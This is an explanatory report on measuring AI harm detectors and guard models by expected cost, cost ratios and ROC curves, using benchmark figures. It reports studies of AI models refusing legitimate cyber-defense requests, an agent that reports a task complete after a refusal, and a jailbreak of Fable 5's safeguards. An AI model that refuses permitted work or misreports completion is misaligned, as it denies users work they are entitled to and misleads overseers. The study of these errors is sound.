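Costs can also vary from item to item. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full payment if it approves a fraud and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate payment. Approving a fraud is therefore about 3 times as costly an error as refusing a legitimate payment when the payment is $50, and about 26 times as costly when it is $1,000. A developer whose detector covers insults and weapons would likewise need a separate cost ratio for each category.

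### Cost per item at the live prevalence

With the false alarm as the unit, the expected cost of one item is

expected cost = π(1 − R)c + (1 − π)F,

where π is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate. The first term is prevalence times the miss rate times the cost of a miss. The second is the share of harmless items times the false-alarm rate, and the cost of a false alarm is 1. On live traffic with c = 200, the expected cost is 0.0300 for A and 0.0410 for B.

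On live traffic, A's 18,981 extra false alarms cost as much as B's 150 extra misses when c is 18,981/150, or about 127. A has the lower expected cost only when c is higher than that.

On the balanced benchmark, A raises only 19 more false alarms than B, so the break-even ratio is 19/150, or 0.127. A developer who believes c is 50 and adds up costs on the benchmark would choose A, because its total is 2,520 and B's is 10,001. On live traffic, A's total would be 22,480 and B's only 10,999.

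Costs have to be calculated at the prevalence expected in use. This does not require a new test set. Ferrer recommends measuring the two error rates on the test data as it is, then entering the expected prevalence in the formula.

| Prevalence | Ratio at which A and B cost the same |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.127 |
| 1% | 12.5 |
| 0.1% | 127 |
| 0.01% | 1,267 |

The prevalence of harmful traffic is usually uncertain too, so the developer has two numbers to estimate. Ferrer shows that they affect the ranking only through one combination:

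α = cπ / (1 − π).

When harm is rare, overestimating prevalence tenfold has almost the same effect as overestimating c tenfold. The combination α is the cost of flagging nothing divided by the cost of flagging everything. A and B have equal expected cost when α is 0.127, both on the benchmark and on live traffic. A developer who can estimate neither c nor π could therefore compare running no filter with refusing every request, and choose A if running no filter would be more than about an eighth as bad.

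### Comparison with having no detector

An expected cost of 0.03 is hard to judge by itself. Ferrer divides expected cost by the cost of the best policy that ignores an item's content, either flagging nothing or flagging everything. At c = 200, flagging nothing costs 0.200 per item and flagging everything costs 0.999. Dividing by 0.200 gives 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B, so A removes 85% of the cost of having no detector and B removes about 80%.

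A normalized cost above 1 means that the developer would do better without the detector.

| Cost ratio c | Normalized cost of A | Normalized cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.03 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 2.00 |

When a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm (c = 10), A does more harm than good, because it raises 21 false alarms for every catch. The policy with the lowest expected cost is to flag nothing when c is below 1.25, use B when c is between 1.25 and 127, use A when c is between 127 and about 19,600, and flag everything when c is higher.

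F1 has no such reference point. In Ferrer's example, a detector misses 10 of 100 harmful items and wrongly flags 90 of 900 harmless ones. It makes 100 errors, the same number as a program that flags nothing, so its normalized cost at c = 1 is 1. But its F1 is 0.64, far above the 0.18 for flagging everything. Ferrer traces this to the denominator of the F-measure. If two detectors have the same weighted number of errors, the one that flags more items gets the higher score, whether or not its flags are correct. An evaluator who wants catching harmful items to count for more can raise c instead. At c = 2, the same detector's normalized cost is 0.55.

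### The threshold that minimizes cost

A known cost ratio also determines the best threshold. Suppose the detector outputs calibrated probabilities, and an item has probability s of being harmful. Passing the item costs s × c on average, and flagging it costs 1 − s. Flagging is cheaper when

s > 1 / (1 + c).

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 0.5% if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm (c = 200). In the second case, a company should flag a request even if it has a 99% chance of being harmless. Elkan makes the same point about large card payments, which a bank can rationally refuse even when they are probably legitimate. Unlike the threshold that maximizes F1, the threshold that minimizes expected cost does not depend on the detector's quality or on the other items in the batch.

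The probabilities must be correct for the proportion of harmful items in real traffic, but many detectors are trained on data with a far higher proportion. Elkan gives a correction based on Bayes' rule. If a detector's scores are calibrated for a balanced data set, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of only 0.9% when one item in 1,000 is harmful. The cost-minimizing threshold for c = 200 is then a score of about 83%. The correction assumes that only the proportions change and that harmful items look the same in the training data and in real traffic, which is doubtful when attackers keep inventing new prompts. If the scores are not calibrated, Ferrer advises recalibrating them or choosing the threshold by testing different values on data.

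The example evaluates A and B at only one threshold each, and neither threshold is necessarily the best for c = 200. B might have a lower expected cost than A if its threshold were lower. A fair comparison uses the threshold that minimizes each detector's expected cost at the given cost ratio.

### When the cost ratio is only roughly known

Developers rarely know c exactly, but they may be able to give a range. If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even ratio, they can choose a detector without a more precise estimate. For example, a developer who thinks c is between 300 and 5,000 should choose A. Fields such as medicine and speech processing have developed several methods for cases where the range includes the break-even ratio.

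Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte described in a 2006 article, put all cost ratios on one chart. They require only each detector's recall and false-alarm rate. The horizontal axis is

x = cπ / (cπ + 1 − π),

which runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. The height of the curve is the expected cost as a share of the largest possible cost, the cost of getting every item wrong. It equals (1 − R)x + F(1 − x), so each operating point becomes a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. A's line rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and B's from 0.001 to 0.20. They cross at x = 0.112, the point where α is 0.127. Flagging nothing and flagging everything are the two diagonals, so a reader can see where each detector is worth using. If the threshold can move, the detector has one line for every threshold, and the lowest line at each point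 gives its best cost. The chart assumes that the error rates will be the same in use as in the test.

Net benefit comes from decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 to evaluate medical tests. Its extra input is a threshold probability p, the risk at which a doctor and patient would just choose treatment. That probability implies a cost ratio, since p = 1/(1 + c). The formula is

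net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p),

where N is the number of items and p/(1 − p) equals 1/c. The result is the number of catches per item after a deduction for false alarms. At c = 200, A's net benefit is 850 catches per million items and B's is 795, out of a possible 1,000. A decision curve plots net benefit against p, next to the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Ferrer shows that net benefit is expected cost in another form, but prefers normalized cost because a value of 1 always marks the best policy that ignores the items. The method assumes that people act on the threshold that matches their costs.

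Costs over a range of thresholds can also be averaged into one score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Earlier work had shown that this score equals the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally, if the user always sets the threshold to match the costs. This average suits harm detectors poorly because cost ratios above 127 correspond to thresholds below 0.8% and so get less than 1% of the weight.

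Flores and colleagues derive a version of the Brier score that averages only over decision thresholds between two chosen limits. They tested it on breast cancer predictions, for which different authorities suggest preventive treatment at risk levels from 1.66% to 3%, equivalent to cost ratios from about 59 to 32. One model, adjusted for a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score of four, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. On the version limited to the 1.66% to 3% range, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. The calculation needs model outputs that users can treat as probabilities.

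Even when the limits on c are agreed, the choice of average can change which detector is better. Suppose a developer is sure only that c lies between 50 and 500. If every ratio in that range is equally likely and a false alarm always costs 1, the average ratio is 275, and A is better. Flores and colleagues instead weight every threshold equally and make the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1. For A and B at their fixed operating points, this is equivalent to using a single ratio of about 92, and B is better. The break-even ratio of 127 tells the developer more than either average.

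The H-measure also averages over cost ratios. *Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2024) describes software that calculates it from a detector's scores, the correct labels and a distribution of weights over the possible ratios. The software finds the threshold with the lowest cost for each ratio, then takes the weighted average of those costs. The H-measure is 1 minus that average divided by the average for a trivial classifier, so higher is better. In one medical example, two classifiers made 49 and 50 errors on 221 patients, but their H-measures were 0.48 and 0.37 because the first did better at many other thresholds.

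The H-measure applies the same weights to all detectors, unlike AUROC, the common ranking score it was designed to replace. But users who accept the default weights may not realize that these give the most weight to a cost ratio equal to the test set's ratio of harmless to harmful items, which is 1 on the example's benchmark and 999 on its live traffic. Flores and colleagues object that users have no good way to choose or justify the spread of a distribution of weights. The H-measure also assumes that the threshold will be the best one for the actual costs. Hand and colleagues caution that measures averaged over thresholds may rank classifiers differently from how they perform at the one threshold in use.

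Evaluations of speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings are of the same person, fix the cost of each type of error. The standard measure, the detection cost function, is an expected cost, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses it in its periodic evaluations of these systems. It combines the system's decisions, the error costs and an assumed prevalence into a single number. The decisions depend on the system's own threshold, so a badly set threshold counts against the system.

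Scoring detectors with one set of costs works only if everyone has the same application in mind. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) note in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* that missing a match may be much worse when searching for a speaker than when controlling access to a bank account. If the costs are unknown during development, they recommend a system that outputs probabilities, which each user can combine with their own costs. They would judge those probabilities by the Brier score or by cross-entropy, a similar score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

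### Informedness and its one cost ratio

Informedness, which medical researchers call the Youden index, is recall minus the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags nothing or everything scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1. A scores 0.930 and B scores 0.799. Prevalence does not appear in the formula, so these values are the same on the benchmark and on live traffic.

Avela proved that no fixed β makes the F-measure agree with total cost, but found that informedness (recall minus the false-alarm rate) agrees with it at one cost ratio. If a miss costs as much as c false alarms, then catching one more harmful item while raising c more false alarms leaves total cost unchanged. With H harmful and K harmless items, this raises recall by 1/H and the false-alarm rate by c/K, so informedness also stays unchanged only if c = K/H.

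The matching ratio is therefore the number of harmless items per harmful one. It is 1 on a balanced benchmark and 999 on the example's live traffic, and it would be 999,999 if one item in a million were harmful. A has higher informedness than B in every case, although B has the lower expected cost on live traffic whenever c is below 127. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed, ranks detectors identically and so rests on the same assumption.

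Avela considers informedness safer than the F-measure when the true ratio is close to K/H. In an illustration where the two ratios differed by 10%, informedness was less biased than the F-measure. But the severity of a miss does not generally depend on how rare harmful requests are. If attacks became ten times rarer, informedness would weight each miss about ten times more heavily.

### The C-score, a replacement for F1

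In cybersecurity, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, proposed a cost-based measure that uses the same ingredients as F1:

C-score = (1/precision − 1) × recall + c × (1 − recall).

Lower values are better. In terms of the counts, the formula reduces to (FP + c × FN)/H, the total cost per harmful item. On live traffic with c = 200, this cost is 30.0 for A and 41.0 for B.

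Marwah and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five data sets, covering network attacks, card fraud, phishing and software vulnerabilities. They set each classifier's threshold once to maximize F1 and once to minimize the C-score, and compared the resulting costs.

| Cost ratio c | Average saving from the C-score threshold | Range over the five data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 44% to 86% |
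| 1 | 6% | 0% to 17% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% to 53% |

The paper reports an average saving of 49% when the costs are unequal, which combines the first and last rows. For a harm detector, where a miss is usually the worse error, the 33% saving is more relevant. Even that figure is probably optimistic, because the paper describes no separate test data, and a threshold chosen to minimize cost on one set of data will always have a cost at least as low as any other threshold's on the same data.

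In the middle row (c = 1), the F1 threshold differed noticeably from the cost-minimizing threshold on two data sets, even though Marwah and colleagues say that F1 treats both errors equally. On the vulnerability data, the F1 threshold gave 53% precision and 64% recall, while the cost-minimizing threshold gave 94% precision and 25% recall. At the F1 of 0.58 reached on this data, maximizing F1 treats one catch as worth about 2.4 false alarms, so the F1 threshold allowed many more false alarms.

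The C-score avoids the main objection to F1 because it uses the same cost ratio for every detector. Two detectors with the same C-score on a test set have the same total cost, even if they make different errors. But the score still varies with prevalence. Marwah and colleagues say that it does not depend directly on prevalence, but it contains precision, which does. At c = 50, detector A's C-score is 2.5 on the benchmark and detector B's is 10.0, while on live traffic they are 22.5 and 11.0. In their experiment, the validation data had the same mix as the training data because the mix in real use was unknown. In three of the five data sets, 40% to 45% of the items were attacks or phishing sites.

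The C-score also has no upper limit, and Marwah and colleagues concede that its value means little by itself. A detector that flags nothing has a C-score of c, so dividing by c gives a more readable number. For A on live traffic, this is 30.0/200 = 0.15, the same normalized cost as before. The C-score can be used to calculate costs from precision, recall and a cost ratio, but it adds no information beyond expected cost.

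### The objection that costs are guesses

The main argument against expected cost is that the costs are usually unknown. Avela accepts that they are rarely available and hard to estimate, and that any particular choice may look arbitrary. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues find it very difficult in practice to get a single value from users. They add that most new classification methods have no specific application, so there are no users to ask. A developer could also pick a ratio that makes a favored detector win. For A and B, that means a ratio above or below 127, depending on which one the developer favors.

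Avela replies that using a measure without stated costs is also arbitrary. Such measures still weigh misses against false alarms, but the weight is implicit in the formula.

| Measure | Cost ratio it applies on live traffic | Detector it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | B |
| F1 | 22 at A's score, 2.5 at B's | B |
| Informedness | 999 | A |
| Expected cost | The developer's estimate | A above 127, B below |

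Developers who choose a weapons detector by accuracy accept a ratio of 1, which few of them would defend. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one each on machine learning, algorithmic fairness and health. At the machine learning and fairness conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy.

The reply is convincing about the choice of measure, because readers can criticize and change a stated guess. But stating a guess does not make it more accurate, and a cost given to three decimal places can look more certain than it is. Ferrer and colleagues would choose the measure before any model or data set and keep it after seeing the results, which rules out picking a convenient ratio afterward. If recall and the false-alarm rate are published with the cost, readers who disagree with the ratio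 or the prevalence can recalculate the cost using their own values.

A harder problem is that costs may not add up. Marwah and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which security staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore all of them. The last thousand of A's 19,980 false alarms could then do more damage than the first thousand, and no single value of c would capture that. Adding up costs also assumes that decisions are independent, which is not true for a review team with a fixed daily quota. With a quota, though, the detector with the most catches is best at any cost ratio.

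## What misses and false alarms cost in different uses

Calculating expected cost requires the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, which no test set contains. The ratio depends on what someone could do with a harmful answer the detector missed, and on what a harmless user loses when the detector blocks theirs. It could be in the thousands for requests about biological weapons, but below 1 for some cybersecurity requests, where a false alarm would be worse than a miss.

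### Where the ratio comes from

Most misses do no harm, so the average cost of a miss is the chance that the answer contributes to harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose one missed weapons request in ten million contributes to an attack that does $10 billion in damage. The average miss then costs $1,000. If a refusal wastes $2 worth of a harmless user's time, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is 500. These figures are invented, and the chance of an attack is the hardest to estimate. If it were ten times lower, the ratio would be 50, and detector B would replace A as the cheaper one on the example's live traffic.

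A missed jailbreak matters only to the extent that it enables harm that would not have happened anyway. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, and its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In one of the scale's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

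The cost of a false alarm depends on how the system responds to a flag. Fable 5 passes flagged biology requests to a weaker model, which still answers. If a false alarm then costs the user $0.20 instead of $2, the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost rises from 500 to 5,000, although misses are no more dangerous. A milder response to flags therefore justifies a lower threshold. The weaker model helps someone who wants to understand a lab result, but a virologist may get little from it.

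### Four uses compared

| Use | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false alarm | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Victims of an attack, who had no part in the conversation | Patients, students, clinicians and researchers | The developer can lift a block, but nobody can take back an answer or reverse deaths |
| Ordinary toxicity | The reader or target of the text | The person whose message the filter stops | Moderators can delete or restore a message |
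| Cybersecurity requests | Owners and users of the attacked systems | Defenders, and everyone who relies on their systems | Owners can restore some systems, but not recover stolen secrets or time lost during an attack |
| Human review of flagged conversations | Victims of any later misuse by the same account | Reviewers, and users whose conversations they read | Reviewers can dismiss a flag or reopen an account, but not restore privacy |

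Anthropic blocked nearly all biology use when it launched Fable 5, citing the possibility of catastrophic misuse. It expected many false alarms, but the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months, even from people with no interest in biology. Since the August update, false alarms have mainly affected professional researchers, because the detector still flags virology, toxicology and molecular design. Legitimate work in these fields can closely resemble weapons work. For example, makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. If a block delays a treatment, it also harms the patients who need it.

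For insults and profanity, misses and false alarms are closer to equally harmful. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a guard model for Taiwan at Chunghwa Telecom's laboratories. In *TWGuard*, they report that false alarms in their own deployments can substantially worsen the user's experience and raise maintenance costs. Their annotators labeled a prompt harmful only if it clearly needed blocking. Merely sensitive prompts were left to the chatbot, which can give a balanced answer, while a filter can only pass or block them.

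In cybersecurity, the harm from a miss ranges from severe to negligible. If a detector misses a request for ransomware, the resulting attack can shut down a hospital. Other requests look for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic shares the security community's view that finding and responsibly disclosing these helps defenders more than attackers. If many other models can also find the flaw, a miss does almost no harm, while a false alarm may leave the flaw unfixed.

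A miss can also have serious consequences for the developer even when it does little harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this gave attackers nothing new because many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from June 12 to July 1. It then trained a detector that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

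When people review flagged conversations later, a false alarm mainly wastes the reviewer's time. At five minutes per conversation, detector A's 20,930 flags per million items take 1,744 hours to read, and B's 1,799 flags take 150. A catches 150 more harmful items than B, and each one takes more than 10 extra hours of reading on average. A company might accept that for weapons but not for insults. If the detector misses a conversation, it may still flag the same account later.

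### The case for putting recall first

The argument for recall is that a miss may be a disaster, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) apply this argument to harmful content in general. They call recall the critical metric and rank 14 open models by it on 79,331 items from four public data sets, but they don't estimate how much harm either error does.

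| Data set | Contents | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests written to test models' safeguards | 103 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | Forbidden requests that a model should refuse | 154 | 0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores | 31,583 | 35,938 |
| BeaverTails | Text that human annotators labeled by type of harm | 11,553 | 0 |

Harsh and colleagues report each model's recall and precision. These figures and the number of items in each class determine the false-alarm rate in the last column.

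| Model | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 77.2% | 24% |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
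| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 74.0% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

The paper also charts the four counts for each model, but for most models they don't match the reported precision. For Nemotron Safety, for example, the charted counts give a false-alarm rate of 39% instead of 31%.

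Qwen Guard has the highest recall, but it flags two-thirds of the benchmark, including 46% of the harmless items. A program that flagged everything would have perfect recall, and its F1 of 0.707 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 models. Even a developer who cares mostly about misses therefore needs some limit on false alarms.

Much of Qwen Guard's lead comes from the threshold Harsh and colleagues chose. The model labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and they count "controversial" as a flag. If they had counted only "unsafe", its recall would have been 46.8%, placing it tenth, and its false-alarm rate would have been about 7%, the same as GPT-OSS Safeguard's. At that rate, Qwen Guard catches about 1.9 times as many harmful items as GPT-OSS Safeguard, compared with 3.4 times as many in the published ranking.

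The false-alarm rates are a poor guide to live traffic. All the harmless items come from RealToxicityPrompts, and they count as harmless because Perspective, an automatic scorer, rated their toxicity at 0.5 or lower. When Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs, Qwen Guard flagged the same 53,000 or so items each time, but its false-alarm rate works out to about 25% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 58% with one of 0.7.

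Chu and colleagues found very different false-alarm rates on a set of 665 prompts from Taiwan, in which the harmless prompts had low toxicity scores. A larger version of Qwen Guard, with "controversial" again counted as a flag, wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly flagged 7.0%, the highest rate of any model in that test, although its 7% on the other benchmark was the lowest of 14.

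The benchmark also leaves out much of the material where recall matters most. Harsh and colleagues removed cybercrime from HarmBench, and terrorism and weapons from BeaverTails, because their framework classes these as security rather than safety. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items that remain. On StrongREJECT, Qwen Guard caught only 55% of the requests, while five other models caught all of them.

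On the benchmark, Qwen Guard's errors do less total harm than Nemotron Safety's if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. With the same error rates but only one harmful item in 1,000, a miss would have to be about 2,200 times as bad for Qwen Guard to do less harm. A ratio that high is plausible for weapons content but not for profanity, so whether to favor recall depends on the use.

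### The case for capping false alarms

Nearly all users are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. A developer can cap that rate by using harmless traffic to set the detector's threshold, without estimating how much harm a catastrophe would cause.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse requests from people who defend computer systems. The 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

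| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These are refusals by the models, not flags from a separate detector. The 12.2% also includes deflections and answers too general to use. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls all of it outright refusal, which doesn't match the paper's definition. The data contain no harmful requests, so they can't show how many attackers the same models would have stopped. Newer models may also behave differently.

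A detector could easily make the same mistakes, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when the user mentioned being authorized, possibly because attackers make the same claim. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that its detectors are not meant to block, so blocking them would be a false alarm under that policy.

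Campbell and colleagues argue that safeguards burden defenders rather than attackers, since attackers can choose models without safeguards, while defenders usually work for organizations that require them. If so, a miss does less harm than it seems to, because the attacker could have used an unprotected model instead. This argument is weaker when the protected model is much more capable than any unprotected one. Anthropic claims that the model underlying Fable 5 is better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

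Security researchers complained about false alarms as soon as Fable 5 was released in June 2026. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quoted one who said that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic cited complaints that the safeguards were overly broad as a sign of their strength. But complaints are evidence only of false alarms, and a detector with poor recall could draw just as many.

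Complaints also can't show how common false alarms are. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. False alarms therefore occur in at most about 5% of harmless sessions, but the average covers all users, and a security researcher could be flagged in most sessions without changing it much.

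### Who gets the false alarms

Language and region can also concentrate errors on particular users. In a test by Chu and colleagues, Qwen Guard flagged 21 of 532 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. Eighteen of the 21 were about politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. If a tenth of the harmless prompts had been political, the false-alarm rate would have been about 34% on those and 0.6% on the rest, a difference the overall rate would not show.

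Llama Guard 3 mostly made the opposite error on the same test, missing 58 of 133 harmful prompts (43.6%), many of which used local slang or indirect insults. The model that Chu and colleagues trained on Taiwanese data missed only 6% and raised a single false alarm, but its training data came from the same pool as the test. They did not run a matching test in another Mandarin-speaking region, so it is unclear how much of the gap is specific to Taiwan.

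Developers can check whether errors are concentrated in some groups by calculating the miss and false-alarm rates separately for each language, region or occupation they can identify. Total cost is the same whether twenty people get one false alarm each or one person gets all twenty, but the person who gets all twenty may stop using the product.

### Misses of unequal severity

A single cost ratio assigns the same cost to every miss, although harm varies widely within a category. A more accurate total gives each harmful item its own cost and adds up the costs of the items the detector misses. Weighted recall uses the same weights, dividing the combined severity of the items the detector catches by the combined severity of all harmful items.

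Two models from the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of violent and profane items, and the developer considers violent items ten times as serious.

| | EthicalEye | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on violence | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| Recall on profanity | 92.3% | 14.4% |
| Ordinary recall on the mix | 55% | 42% |
| Weighted recall on the mix | 25% | 65% |

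EthicalEye catches more items, but ShieldGemma catches far more of the serious ones.

Anthropic's severity scale is one possible source of weights. Its levels run from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last. If each step is a factor of five, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1. The scale rates jailbreak techniques, not single requests, so a developer would have to adapt it.

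Severity weights are as open to dispute as the cost ratio. They also make the result depend on a small number of items, because severe cases are usually rare. The benchmark has 5,600 items on profanity but only 173 on suicide and self-harm.

### Repeated attempts

Recall describes a single attempt, but someone whose request fails can try again. If a detector has recall R and its misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is 1 − Rⁿ.

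| Attempts | A (95% recall) | B (80% recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

To keep the chance at 5% over 20 attempts, a detector would need a recall of about 99.7%.

An attacker's true chance of succeeding within 20 attempts could be well below or well above 64%, because real attempts are not independent. Many detectors give identical text the same score every time, so repeating a request changes nothing, and similar requests tend to get similar scores. In an extreme case, a detector always misses the requests of one attacker in twenty and always catches the rest. Its recall is still 95%, but a given attacker's chance of success is only 5%. But attackers can also learn from refusals, and a technique that works once may work again and spread to other people.

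Failed attempts also leave evidence. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts against detector A draws 19 flags on average, and a reviewer who looks at whole accounts is likely to notice them. Anthropic's scale rates a jailbreak as less severe if it takes many retries, because the retries make it harder to turn into a working attack.

The chance to try again also makes false alarms less serious, since a harmless user can often reword a question in a minute. Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent may not be able to do this. An agent that gets a refusal while responding to an intrusion could leave the system exposed and still report the task as complete.

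## Ranking scores and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A developer who can't estimate the cost ratio can't calculate expected cost, and may not have chosen a threshold yet. Ranking scores require neither a cost ratio nor a chosen threshold, because they measure how reliably a detector scores harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. AUROC is common in research on jailbreak detectors, but a detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still catch no attacks at the false-alarm rates a company would accept.

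### The ROC curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's operating points across all thresholds, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect detector's curve runs up the left edge and along the top, while random scores produce a diagonal.

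AUROC is the area under this curve. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scores, and it equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) calculate it for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The AUROC on 894 patients was 0.91, so in 91% of pairs of one malignant and one benign tumor, the malignant tumor got the higher estimate. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.91 if every estimate were divided by 100. But doctors who relied on those estimates would then advise even the patients at highest risk against advanced surgery.

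Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, so the ROC curve doesn't depend on prevalence. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) checked this in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* by simulating three classifiers on test sets with 1, 9 and 99 negatives per positive. Each classifier had the same median AUROC at all three ratios.

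On the ROC plot, operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − π)/(πc), where π is prevalence and c is the cost ratio. On the example's live traffic with c = 200, the slope is about 5, so one more percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if recall rises by at least five points. Going from detector B's operating point to detector A's adds 1.9 points of false alarms and 15 points of recall. That slope of 7.9 is greater than 5, so A has the lower expected cost.

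Some detectors output only yes or no, so they have a single operating point. Joining that point to the two corners of the plot gives an area equal to balanced accuracy, which has the same fixed cost ratio as informedness.

### Same AUROC, opposite errors

Suppose detector X scores 1% of harmless items above every attack and the other 99% below every attack. Its AUROC is 0.99, because a random attack outscores a random harmless item 99% of the time. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags that 1% of harmless items, so X's recall is zero at any false-alarm rate under 1% and 100% above that rate.

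Detector Y scores 99% of attacks above every harmless item and the remaining 1% below every harmless item. Its AUROC is also 0.99.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% | 0% | 99% |
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of 2% | 100% | 99% |
| AUPRC at 50% prevalence | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| AUPRC at 0.1% prevalence | 0.047 | 0.990 |
| Partial AUROC up to a 1% false-alarm rate | 0.497 | 0.995 |
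| Partial AUROC up to a 10% false-alarm rate | 0.947 | 0.995 |

On the example's live traffic, X can catch all 1,000 attacks with 9,990 false alarms, while Y can catch 990 with no false alarms. Y is better unless a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The two have the same AUROC, but they are equally good only when a miss is exactly 999 times as bad.

### The precision-recall curve

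The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under it. Software usually estimates AUPRC by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values found by setting the threshold at each harmful item's score in turn.

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC changes with prevalence. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced benchmark and 0.001 on the example's live traffic.

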